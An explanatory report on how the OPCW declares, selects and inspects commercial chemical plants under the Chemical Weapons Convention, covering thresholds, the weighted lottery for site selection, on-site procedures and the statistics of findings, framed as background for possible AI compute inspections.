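# Routine chemical industry inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether chip and data-center inspections could last as well

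## What the Chemical Weapons Convention asks of commercial chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC, or the Convention) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections to check that its members comply. It has been in force since 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, carries it out. By October 2025 only four states had not joined, according to the OPCW's *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025). OPCW inspectors visit weapons depots, destruction sites, and commercial factories whose owners make solvents, plastics or medicines and have not been accused of breaking the treaty. In India, the National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC) counted 393 routine inspections by the end of November 2024.

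Routine inspections of private factories continued while governments accused one another of using chemical weapons, in disputes over Syria, Russia and Ukraine. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) refers to a growing number of such allegations worldwide. Why did the inspections continue, and could governments arrange something similar for AI compute, meaning the specialized chips used to train and run AI models and the data centers that house them? Both answers depend first on what the Convention bans, because the form of the ban is the reason inspectors enter civilian plants.

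### A ban on purposes

Before the Convention, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of chemical weapons in war. States could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the Convention's negotiators and later worked at the OPCW, notes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that those reservations largely turned the Protocol into a no-first-use treaty.

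Article I of the Convention forbids each State Party (a state bound by the treaty) to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Governments can police a ban on use without looking inside factories, but they can't police a ban on production that way, because many precursors (the ingredients of chemical weapons) and some of the poisons themselves have ordinary uses. Armies used chlorine and phosgene as weapons in the First World War, and the chemical industry now uses both as basic materials.

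A plant's buildings reveal its purpose no better than its chemicals do. In Thakur and Haru's essay collection *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), Ramesh Thakur observes that satellites and high-altitude aircraft let Russia and the United States monitor each other's nuclear programmes, but are less useful for identifying nerve-gas plants, which are hard to tell apart from plants that make weed-killer or ballpoint-pen ink.

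The negotiators therefore defined a chemical weapon by its purpose. Article II, in the OPCW's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where the intended purpose is a permitted one and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". It also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm through those chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with such munitions. Each of these counts on its own. A drum of precursor made for a weapons programme is already a chemical weapon, even if no shell exists to put it in. The permitted purposes are:

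- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful work;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The negotiators defined chemical weapons broadly enough to include precursors and compounds that nobody had yet disclosed. Trapp explains why in a chapter of the collection that Thakur and Haru edited. Toxicity alone was a poor test, because chlorine and phosgene are toxic and industry cannot do without them. A closed list of poisons would have missed new ones. During the talks, the superpowers were developing nerve agents that they might never publicly admit to, as well as binary weapons, in which precursors react with one another to form the agent.

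A definition based on intent is hard to evade but also hard to check, because inspectors cannot observe intent. The wording on types and quantities helps because inspectors can measure those. For example, thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint ink, is one chemical step away from mustard gas. A few tonnes of it would be normal for an ink maker, but a firm with no use for it would need to explain why it had the same amount.

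### The Schedules and other chemical production facilities

An annex to the Convention lists chemicals in three Schedules. These lists help determine which civilian activities governments must report and open to inspection, but the ban on chemical weapons also covers chemicals that are not listed. Chlorine, for example, is not on any Schedule, but it is a chemical weapon when released as one.

The lists run roughly from chemicals with the least civilian use to those that industry makes in bulk. According to NACWC's *Introduction*, Schedule 1 contains chemicals that are chemical weapons or very closely related to them, while Schedule 2 chemicals can be used to make weapons but also have peaceful industrial uses. A fourth category, other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), covers plants that make more than a set tonnage of organic chemicals not on any Schedule.

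| Category | What it covers | A familiar civilian use | Checking under Article VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemical weapons and their closest relatives | Nitrogen mustard, as a cancer drug | Systematic on-site inspection and monitoring with on-site instruments |
| Schedule 2 | Weapons precursors and some toxic chemicals with limited industrial use | Thiodiglycol, in ballpoint ink | Data monitoring and on-site verification |
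| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with a weapons history or weapons potential that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, in making polyurethane foam | Data monitoring and on-site verification |
| OCPFs | Plants making unscheduled organic chemicals | Acetone, in nail-polish remover | Data monitoring and "eventual" on-site verification |

The OCPF category covers plants that make chemicals of no concern in themselves, such as acetone, because a plant equipped to make one organic chemical may be able to make another. Trapp lists the built-in technical capabilities of modern chemical plants among the negotiators' concerns. The drafters were still tentative about inspecting these plants. Article VI refers only to "eventual" inspections and left the member states free to decide against them. The inspections did go ahead, and in India they are the largest group, at 226 of the 393 inspections that NACWC recorded.

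Article VI gives each State Party the right to develop, produce, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In return, the state must declare the relevant chemicals and facilities every year and give inspectors access to them. Inspectors must avoid undue intrusion into legitimate chemical activity, and nobody may apply the article in a way that hampers economic or technological development. In practice, a plant owner has to supply data every year and let an inspection team in if the OPCW selects the site.

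### Who decides and who pays

The Convention binds states, which apply it to companies through national law. Under Article VII, every State Party must make the prohibited activities a crime on its territory and set up a National Authority, the government office that collects companies' declarations and escorts the inspectors, who come from The Hague. Britain's National Authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), which takes its powers from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996.

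The OPCW's highest body is the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets once a year and in which every member has one vote. It adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who heads the staff. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) lists 157 states as taking part that November. The Conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus. If it can't, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

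Between those sessions, the Executive Council supervises the work. Its 41 member states are elected for two years. Article VIII divides the seats among the world's regions and, as a rule, reserves 16 for the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, so the countries with the most factories to inspect are assured a say in how inspections run. The OPCW's staff prepare the draft budget, which the Council considers and submits to the Conference. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, the Council may also approve, without going back to the Conference, verification arrangements that the staff have negotiated with a state.

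The Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors, selects industrial sites and inspects them without needing a prior vote of the Council. Its members may not take instructions from any government. According to Trapp, the Secretariat establishes the facts, and the political bodies judge whether they show a violation. The Convention is rather vague about who makes the final judgment. Some negotiators held that each state should assess compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has this power, since two thirds of its members can act without consensus.

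Each member state pays a share of the OPCW's annual budget, based on the United Nations scale. A state that owned chemical weapons must also pay to destroy them and, unless the Council decides otherwise, to have the OPCW verify the destruction. Article VI contains no such rule for industry, so the common budget funds routine factory inspections.

In November 2026, that budget was short by a quarter of its €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid in full (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Sabrina Dallafior, the new Director-General, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The Convention offers little immediate leverage over a late payer, since a member loses its vote only when its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the two preceding full years.

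### Routine checks and accusations

OPCW inspectors do three kinds of checking, which differ in what sets them off and in what they can find.

The largest task of the early decades was to verify the destruction of declared weapons. States that owned chemical weapons had to list them, give inspectors immediate access and destroy them all by 2007, ten years after the treaty entered into force. They finished in July 2023. The declared total was 72,304 tonnes, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) of the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA).

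This work could cover only what governments chose to declare and what inspectors uncovered. In Syria, for example, the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by 2014, yet President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The full extent of the Syrian programme was still undeclared in late 2025.

Article IX also allows a State Party that suspects another of a violation to request a challenge inspection of any facility or location on the other's territory. The accused state must provide access, though it may protect secrets unrelated to the Convention. The Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2006, when Masahiko Asada examined the procedure in the volume by Thakur and Haru. Asada asked whether the treaty needed an intermediate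 kind of inspection, less politically charged than a challenge inspection and more thorough than a routine one.

Investigations of alleged use also start from a suspected breach. Inspectors go to the place of a reported attack, collect samples and interview people. Politics has damaged this type of inspection the most. Trapp judges that the OPCW managed compliance problems well until the sarin and chlorine attacks in the Syrian war. Those attacks, and the use of a chemical weapon in Salisbury, England, polarized its governing bodies, and members disagreed over whether the organisation should identify the perpetrators.

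Industry inspections are routine inspections under Article VI. They do not require an accusation, and a visit implies no suspicion of the company or its government. Inspectors compare the plant with what the government has declared about it and, according to NACWC, check that nobody there is producing Schedule 1 chemicals.

The OPCW's medium-term plan also puts industry verification under a separate goal from challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. A new Office of Special Missions is to coordinate those inspections and investigations. The separation is only partial, because that office works with the same Inspectorate and Verification Division as the rest of the organisation.

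## How plants are declared and chosen for inspection

The Technical Secretariat chooses sites for routine inspection from the declarations that governments submit each year, so it will not choose a plant that its government did not declare.

A hypothetical pesticide maker runs four plants on one site and makes 5,000 tonnes of organic chemicals a year. None of the chemicals is on the Convention's Schedules, but one plant makes 300 tonnes of a compound that contains phosphorus. The site is an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), and its owner has to declare it.

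### Thresholds and deadlines

The Convention's detailed inspection rules are in its Verification Annex. They set the annual quantities of chemicals above which a government must declare a site, and those above which the site is open to routine inspection.

| Category | Declare above | Open to inspection above | How the Secretariat chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical use; any amount at a state's main small-scale facility or for protective purposes | Every declared facility | Regular visits, by risk |
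| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg | Initial visit to every site, then by risk |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | As above |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | As above |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Weighted random draw |
| OCPF: all unscheduled organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Weighted random draw |
| OCPF: one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, made in one plant | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Weighted random draw |

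For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection thresholds are ten times the declaration thresholds. NACWC's *Thresholds* describes this ratio as general, but the table shows that it holds only for Schedule 2. An ink maker that uses 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 precursor, must declare it but is exempt from routine inspection. The Schedule 2 rules cover firms that process or consume the chemicals as well as those that make them. For Schedule 3, governments declare only the sites that produce the chemicals, so a company that buys its phosgene has no Schedule 3 site to declare. These rules appear in *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in Accordance with Article VI*, a copy of the treaty text kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

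The lower OCPF threshold applies to chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine because these elements occur in the classic chemical weapons. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* exempts sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

Governments report each year's activities within 90 days after it ends. They also send forecasts for scheduled chemicals, due 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 and 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3. Britain sent its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025 and its Schedule 1 forecast for 2026 on 20 August 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*.

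An OCPF declaration contains little detail. For the pesticide maker, the government would give the site's name, owner, address, main activities and approximate number of plants. It would report production only in broad bands: 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes for the site and 200 to 1,000 tonnes for the phosphorus plant. It would not have to name any chemicals. Schedule 3 declarations name each chemical and the purpose of making it. Governments also report national imports and exports of Schedule 3 chemicals by partner country, which the Secretariat can compare with the partners' figures. Any member state may ask for the lists of Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs and check them for plants that another state has omitted.

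### Visits by risk and visits by lot

Schedule 2 sites are few enough for the Secretariat to visit them all. The treaty rules, reproduced in Acts Online's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*, require an initial inspection of every site above the inspection threshold. The Secretariat then decides how often to return and how thorough to be, based on the risk posed by the chemical, the plant and the work done there, and on the results of earlier visits.

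There are too many OCPFs for that. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015), a presentation by two OPCW officials, reports 4,278 inspectable OCPFs and 169 budgeted visits for the year. The Verification Annex requires the Secretariat to choose both OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites at random, giving weight to a fair geographical spread and to what it knows about each site. For OCPFs, it must also give weight to proposals by member states. No site may receive more than two of these inspections in a year.

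In the early years of OCPF inspections, which began in 2000, the Secretariat picked a country at random and then a plant within it. Every country had the same chance, so a plant in a country with three OCPFs was far more likely to be picked than one in a country with hundreds. From 2008 the Secretariat drew plants directly, with odds that reflected the number and relevance of each country's sites. It revised the method again for inspections from 2012, to direct more visits to the most relevant plants.

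### How the draw works

The Secretariat gives each OCPF a relevance score, known as A15. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the factors:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

- N is the number of plants on the site that make unscheduled organic chemicals.
- M is 3 if the site makes between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 if it makes less or more than that.
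- G is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the type of product. Pharmaceuticals and pesticides are among the products that score 7.
- P is 7 if any plant on the site makes a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise.
- A is 1 if the site has had no inspection in the past ten years. Otherwise it is the number of years since the last one, divided by ten.

The invented pesticide site scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. A site with one plant that makes 20,000 tonnes of a basic product from the lowest group scores 1. The formula gives very large producers no extra weight, presumably because a plant of that size usually makes one product and is hard to convert. If inspectors had visited the pesticide site two years earlier, its score would drop to about 235.

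The Secretariat then sorts each country's unvisited OPCFs by score and divides them into three equal groups. It combines the top thirds from all countries into pool A, the middle thirds into pool B and the bottom thirds into pool C. Sites that have already been inspected go into pool D, and the Secretariat sets aside a share of the year's visits for them, which was 20% in 2015, or 34 of the 169 visits. Of the remaining visits, 85% go to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. The OPCW describes this split as a balance between targeting and deterrence, since even low-scoring plants have some chance of a visit.

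Within a pool, each country earns geographical points equal to 1 + ½√n, where n is its number of sites in the pool. A country with 4 sites gets 2 points, and a country with 324 sites gets 10. The larger industry has 81 times as many sites but only five times the points, so on this measure each of its plants has about one-sixteenth of the chance. The Secretariat calculates technical points in the same way, replacing n with the sum of the country's A15 scores. Each country's points, divided by the total for all countries, give its geographical share and its technical share of the draw. A single plant's chance in each draw is then:

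½ × (geographical share ÷ number of sites + technical share × plant's A15 ÷ country's total A15)

Before the draw, staff check the declaration data, run simulations and freeze the database. The Director-General then runs the program.

The method favours the more relevant plants. Sites scoring 100 or more made up 22% of inspectable OCPFs but 40% of those selected for 2022, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). Nearly all of this effect comes from the pools. Within pool A, sites scoring below 10 accounted for 14% of sites but 25% of planned visits. This is probably because the Secretariat divides plants into thirds country by country. The top third in a country with a few simple plants can include low scorers, and the geographical points then raise their odds of selection.

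That outcome is partly deliberate. The Executive Council wants at least half of the states with inspectable sites, and preferably 60%, to receive an industry inspection each year. The selection for 2022 covered 42 of the 79 states, or 53%. The Secretariat also changed the selection method in 2019 to make repeat visits in quick succession rarer, after some governments complained about them.

### The dispute over proposals by governments

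The Secretariat's formula for choosing other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) to inspect leaves out proposals by member states, one of the three weights that the Verification Annex prescribes. Under the annex, the Conference was to decide in the third year after the Convention entered into force on what basis members could propose sites, but the members did not agree on a basis. In 2007 the Director-General introduced a method without that weight as an interim measure, and the OPCW still called its successor interim in 2023.

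US diplomats described one discussion of how to select plants in *Cable 04THEHAGUE349*, a 2004 cable published by WikiLeaks. Italy feared that selection would become political if the Secretariat and member states could allot points against individual countries. Brazil wanted any method to respect the Convention's confidentiality rules. India questioned the practice of drawing a country before drawing a plant, which the Secretariat later abandoned. The cable is one delegation's account of one meeting, so it can't show how widely other governments shared Italy's fear.

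The argument for letting governments propose plants is that they may know things that declarations omit. A state with intelligence about a particular plant could direct inspectors there without making the open accusation that a challenge inspection requires. But a plant's owner could then suspect that a rival government was behind any visit, and the host government might treat the visit as an accusation. With a lottery, nobody has to explain why inspectors came to one plant and not another, but a government's suspicions have no influence on the draw, even when they are well founded.

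### The limit for each country

The Verification Annex also caps the combined number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections that one country can receive in a calendar year. The limit is three plus 5% of the sites the country has declared in those two categories, or 20, whichever is lower.

| Declared sites | Three plus 5% | Limit on visits | Largest share of sites visited in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
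| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% |

A country's limit stops growing above 340 sites, so each further plant lowers the average chance of a visit. China reported seven Schedule 3 inspections and 13 OCPF inspections in 2016, which together reach the limit of 20. It also received eight Schedule 2 inspections, which do not count towards the limit.

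In the selection for 2022, the draw reached the limit in some countries, and the Secretariat moved the surplus visits elsewhere. These transfers lowered the correlation between the number of inspectable sites in a country and the number of visits from 0.98 to 0.89. Asia had 59% of the inspectable OCPFs and 51% of the planned visits, while Eastern Europe had 4% of the sites and 8% of the visits.

The cap matters more as inspectors finish visiting the sites in countries with smaller chemical industries. By 2022, three-quarters of the states with inspectable OCPFs had few or no unvisited sites left. Four states still had between 50 and 350 unvisited sites in each of the three pools, so the state with the most could have had about a thousand in total. The OPCW expected four or five states to have many unvisited sites even after nearly all the others had run out. If those states were already receiving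 20 visits a year, extra money for OCPF inspections would do little there and would mostly pay for return visits in other states.

### The odds of a visit

The OPCW made 169 visits in 2015, when 4,278 OCPFs were inspectable, so the average site had a 4% chance of a visit that year, equivalent to one visit every 25 years. The OPCW budgeted only 110 OCPF visits for 2022. If the number of sites was about the same, the chance had fallen to 2.6%, or one visit every 39 years. That assumption is reasonable because the total had changed little over the preceding years, with Sengupta giving a figure of more than 4,560 for the end of 2007. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022), the pandemic held the Secretariat to 38 OCPF visits in 2021, so the chance that year was below 1%.

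These are averages. The pesticide maker, with its high score, would have an above-average chance of a visit in a small country, but perhaps not in a country with a thousand sites, where the cap holds the average to 2% at most. In the calculations that follow, every plant has the same chance of a visit each year, whether or not it was visited the year before.

| Prohibited activity at declared plants | At least one visit, at 4% a year | At least one visit, at 2.6% a year |
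|---|---|---|
| One plant for one year | 4% | 2.6% |
| One plant for ten years | 33% | 23% |
| Ten plants for five years | 87% | 73% |

A government that planned to spread weapons production across its commercial industry for years would therefore have to expect inspectors at one of the plants, though it could reasonably expect none if it needed only a single plant for a few months. Inspectors might also visit a plant without discovering the production, because the host government receives at least 120 hours' notice and the inspectors have to find some trace of the activity.

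The draw does not deter cheating at plants below the thresholds. A small, versatile plant that makes 25 tonnes of a phosphorus compound a year, and less than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals in total, never enters it, and neither does a secret plant. The draw can make declared factories a riskier place to hide a large weapons programme, and so push a determined government towards secret sites, where it can't pass the work off as ordinary business. Finding those sites depends on intelligence agencies and challenge inspections.

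### Late and missing declarations

These odds all depend on governments reporting their plants. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 states declared activities for 2024, and 21 of them missed the deadline of 31 March 2025. A year later, 66 states with activities to declare met the deadline, three fewer than in 2025. Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which met the deadline in 2025, were not among the 66, and the OPCW gave no reason.

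States submit forecasts more reliably. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) shows that 21 of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities met the October 2025 deadline. The other three, Belgium, Finland and Serbia, submitted theirs within the next five weeks. Only Belgium and Türkiye were late with forecasts for Schedules 2 and 3, by a few days.

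A late declaration can keep a site out of the draw or leave the Secretariat working from old information, but a short delay probably does little harm. The Secretariat drew the sites for 2021 in late October 2020 and those for 2022 in early November 2021, more than six months after the declarations were due. Of the 21 states that were late with their 2024 figures, three missed the deadline by one day, and 19 had filed by 1 August 2025. The other two would have missed a draw held at the usual time, as Turkmenistan filed in mid-November and Kuwait on 30 March 2026, almost a year late.

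Governments have become more punctual in filing declarations over the long run. Forty-seven states were late in declaring their activities for 2007, the year the Executive Council formally asked governments to file on time. The number fell to eight for 2018 but rose to 20 for 2023, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). The Secretariat sends reminders, trains officials and offers help to governments that have trouble collecting the data. The Council's own response is mild. In March 2026 it only "noted" the latest report on late declarations, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

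Missing declarations are harder to deal with than late ones. Eight states that had declared activities for 2022 sent nothing for 2023, and the Secretariat had to ask them whether they still had anything to declare. Tonga had not submitted even its initial declaration by the end of 2024. About half of the Convention's members file no annual declaration, and most of them probably have no plants above the thresholds. But the Convention does not require states with nothing to declare to say so, so the Secretariat cannot tell whether a state that files nothing has no such plants or has failed to report them.

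## What inspectors do at a plant

A hypothetical British ink maker uses 30 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. That is three times the inspection threshold for this Schedule 2 precursor, so the Technical Secretariat can send a team to its site. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets general rules for every visit and further rules for each category of plant.

### Notice and arrival

For a Schedule 2 site, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Secretariat to notify the government at least 48 hours before the team reaches the plant. The notice names the site and the inspectors, and gives the type of inspection and when and where the team will arrive in the country. The government has one hour to acknowledge it. Britain's National Authority then telephones the company straight away, according to the authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

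The team usually has two to four members, all full-time OPCW staff with diplomatic immunity. British escorts, normally two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down, meet the team at the airport. The team hands over its mandate, a document signed by the Director-General that sets the inspection's aims and limits what the inspectors may do. The escorts check the inspectors' passports and compare their equipment, which arrives in sealed bags, with the OPCW's approved list. The team should be at the plant within 12 hours of landing.

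Some governments also send their own officials ahead of the inspectors. In the United States, an advance team generally reaches the area one or two days after the OPCW gives notice and helps the company prepare if it wants help, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that hosts inspections at most private plants. Advance teams save time during the inspection, but they could also let a government with something to hide put officials on the site before the inspectors arrive.

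### Briefing and tour

The inspectors arrive knowing little about how the plant works, because companies do not declare their manufacturing processes. A company representative briefs them for up to three hours on the site's layout, products, safety rules and records. The team then proposes an inspection plan, which lists the areas it wants to see and in what order, and discusses it with the company and the escorts.

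The time limit starts only after the briefing. A Schedule 2 inspection may last up to 96 hours, and the team has another 24 hours to finish its preliminary findings. Including the briefing, the ink maker could host inspectors for a little over five days. Inspectors could in principle work day and night, but in Britain they try to keep to the plant's normal hours.

At the ink plant, inspectors would follow the thiodiglycol from the delivery area through the feed pipes to the reaction vessels, and from there to storage and waste treatment. They look at the vessels from the outside and may not operate any equipment. If they need a valve opened or a sample drawn, they ask the plant's staff to do it. They may also ask to see laboratories, warehouses, disused plants, and the site's fire station and first-aid room.

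The British guide tells companies to expect inspectors to ask what the vessels are made of, how the plant filters its air, whether it has vapour detectors or high-security fencing, and what medicines its first-aiders keep. It doesn't explain why they ask, but the answers presumably help inspectors judge whether the plant could handle something far more toxic than its declared product. Corrosion-resistant vessels and heavy air filtration would look odd in a simple ink factory, though other companies have ordinary uses for both.

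Inspectors may interview staff with government officials present. They may also request photographs, which the hosts take for them. If something remains unclear, the government's representative must try to explain it during the inspection. The team records any question still open at the end.

### Checking the records

After the tour, inspectors review the paperwork. At a Schedule 2 site, they check the declarations for the three previous calendar years and records up to the day of the visit. They draw up a mass balance, which compares the amount of a chemical that came in with the amount the company can account for.

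Suppose the ink maker reports that it began the year with 3 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 30 more, used 28 in ink, lost 1 as waste and had 4 left at the end. These figures balance, with 33 tonnes on each side. But if the production logs show only enough ink to account for 23 of those 28 tonnes, 5 tonnes are missing, and the company has to explain where they went.

All these records come from the company, which could falsify them. The check is still useful because inspectors can compare many kinds of document, including purchase invoices, batch records, delivery notes, export papers and stock counts. A forger would have to make three years of these records agree with one another and with the stock in the warehouse. Forty-eight hours is very little time to do that, though it may be enough to move some drums.

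### Sampling

Inspectors can also take samples to check for scheduled chemicals that the company has not declared. Plant staff normally draw the samples while inspectors and escorts watch, and the government may keep a portion of each. For sampling, the OPCW adds about two inspectors and brings its own instruments. The British guide recommends about 20 square metres of laboratory space for the instruments. The analysis covers only scheduled chemicals, which helps protect trade secrets.

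The team tests samples at the site if it can. If it has to send them away, at least two laboratories designated by the OPCW must analyse them. The Verification Annex lets inspectors remove samples from a Schedule 2 site when they consider it necessary. The British guide is more restrictive, and describes removal as a last resort that needs the National Authority's agreement.

Inspectors seldom take samples. They did so in nine of the 241 industry inspections in 2018, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019). These were seven of the 42 Schedule 2 inspections and two of the 169 OCPF inspections. Under the Annex, sampling "shall be undertaken" at Schedule 2 sites, but the OPCW evidently does not treat this as a duty to sample on every visit.

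Inspectors sometimes take samples at OCPFs too. They did so at one in Britain in 2025, for the second year running, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Even rare sampling may have some deterrent effect, because a company can't be sure in advance that inspectors won't take samples at its plant.

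### The report and the follow-up

Within 24 hours of finishing, the team goes through its preliminary findings with the company and the escorts. The OPCW's template for findings at OCPFs lists the declared figures beside those the inspectors verified, and has a section for unresolved issues. The company can point out mistakes and confidential details. The team leader and a government representative both sign the document, though the representative's signature only acknowledges that the government has seen the contents. In Britain, the escorts check before the team leaves that it has erased its computers' hard drives and is taking no documents without the company's consent.

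The inspectors have ten days to write a confidential final report, though in Britain and the United States it usually arrives after about two weeks. The government can add comments, and the report must reach the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. If nothing is outstanding, the OPCW and the National Authority close their files. Otherwise, the company may have to correct its declaration. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security sends the company a letter listing what it still has to do.

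To save money, the OPCW often combines two inspections in one trip. It carried out 57 of these "sequential" inspections in 2018, and 15 of the 17 states that received at least four industry inspections that year accepted the practice.

### What inspectors find

US companies receive no pass or fail grade, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. The OPCW instead sorts discrepancies by how serious they are:

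- **Gather further information** covers small differences between the declaration and the site, such as an outdated company name or the wrong number of plants. The company usually corrects them in its next declaration.
- **An issue requiring further attention (IRFA)** is a more serious error or omission, such as an undeclared plant that the company should have declared, or a badly wrong production figure. The company and its government normally have to correct the declaration and submit it again.
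- **An uncertainty** means that inspectors could not confirm something essential. They may have lacked the records for a mass balance, or have had too little access to rule out the production of Schedule 1 chemicals.

The inspection team's leader may tell the hosts which category seems likely, but the Secretariat decides the category in The Hague while preparing the final report.

Small discrepancies are common, especially at OCPFs and on first visits, according to the British guide. The OPCW's yearly overviews give the number of inspections with IRFAs, but not the number of small discrepancies. The figures below come from summaries the OPCW published in 2013 and each year from 2015 to 2019.

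| Year | Industry inspections | Inspections with an IRFA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 219 | 19 | 8.7% |
| 2014 | 241 | 22 | 9.1% |
| 2015 | 241 | 10 | 4.1% |
| 2016 | 241 | 19 | 7.9% |
| 2017 | 241 | 23 | 9.5% |
| 2018 | 241 | 13 | 5.4% |

Over these six years, about one in 13 industry inspections led to an IRFA. For 2013, the OPCW (2014) gave only a combined figure of 23 for industrial and weapons sites.

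Uncertainties are much rarer. The OPCW recorded none in 2012 and two in 2013, again without separating factories from weapons sites, and its overviews for 2014 to 2018 mention none. It also reported that inspectors met their aims at every inspection in 2013, so either they resolved the two uncertainties or the OPCW did not count them as failures.

When there is an uncertainty, the Director-General first asks the government for an explanation. If that does not settle the question, or if the facts suggest a breach, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council without delay. An uncertainty is not a finding that a state has broken the treaty, but governments have good reason to avoid one, since the British guide warns that other member states would take it as a sign of non-compliance. In Britain, a company that caused an uncertainty by failing to keep proper records or refusing access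 could face prosecution.

The low numbers suggest that declarations are mostly accurate at the plants inspectors visit. They are weaker evidence that nobody has misused a declared plant, because the visits are short and the hosts expect them.

### Shorter visits to Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs

Inspections of Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs are shorter than those of Schedule 2 sites, and inspectors need the host government's agreement for more of what they do. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets the rules for Schedule 3, and its section on OCPFs largely repeats them.

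| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before arrival at the plant | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum duration, unless both sides agree to extend | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Aims | Check declared activities and quantities, the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody has diverted Schedule 2 chemicals to weapons | Check declared activities and the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals | Same as Schedule 3 |
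| Access to records | Government must provide it | By agreement | By agreement |
| Access to other parts of the site | Government must grant it, within agreed limits | By agreement | By agreement |
| Off-site analysis of samples | If inspectors consider it necessary | Only with the government's consent | Only with the government's consent |
| Average effort in 2018 | 23 inspector-days | 10 inspector-days | 10 inspector-days |

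Schedule 1 facilities get the least warning, 24 hours before the team enters the country, or 72 hours for a first inspection. The Convention sets no limit on how long Schedule 1 inspections last.

At an OCPF, the government may also restrict access to the declared plants under managed access, which lets a site protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. India's National Authority for the CWC says in *Chemical Industry Inspections* that an OCPF visit is usually a kind of site tour. These visits are among the least thorough industry inspections, and they made up 70% of the total in 2018.

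Some governments give inspectors more access than the treaty requires. Under the Convention, inspectors see an OCPF's records only by agreement, but US rules require the company to provide the records that support its declaration. Under British guidance, OCPF owners should likewise have the previous year's production and sales records ready.

### The pandemic and the return of practical training

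All of this depends on inspectors being able to travel. Inspections in India fell from 25 in 2019 to seven in 2020 and ten in 2021, then recovered to 22 in 2022, according to India's National Authority for the CWC, in *Verification*. OCPFs accounted for 19 of the 25 inspections in 2019 but none of the ten in 2021, seven of which were at Schedule 2 sites. That would fit a decision to prioritize the riskier chemicals, though one country's figures can't establish it. Britain's Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections fell from seven in 2019 to one in 2020. They rose to four in 2021, fell to one again in 2022, and did not exceed the 2019 figure until 2024, when there were nine.

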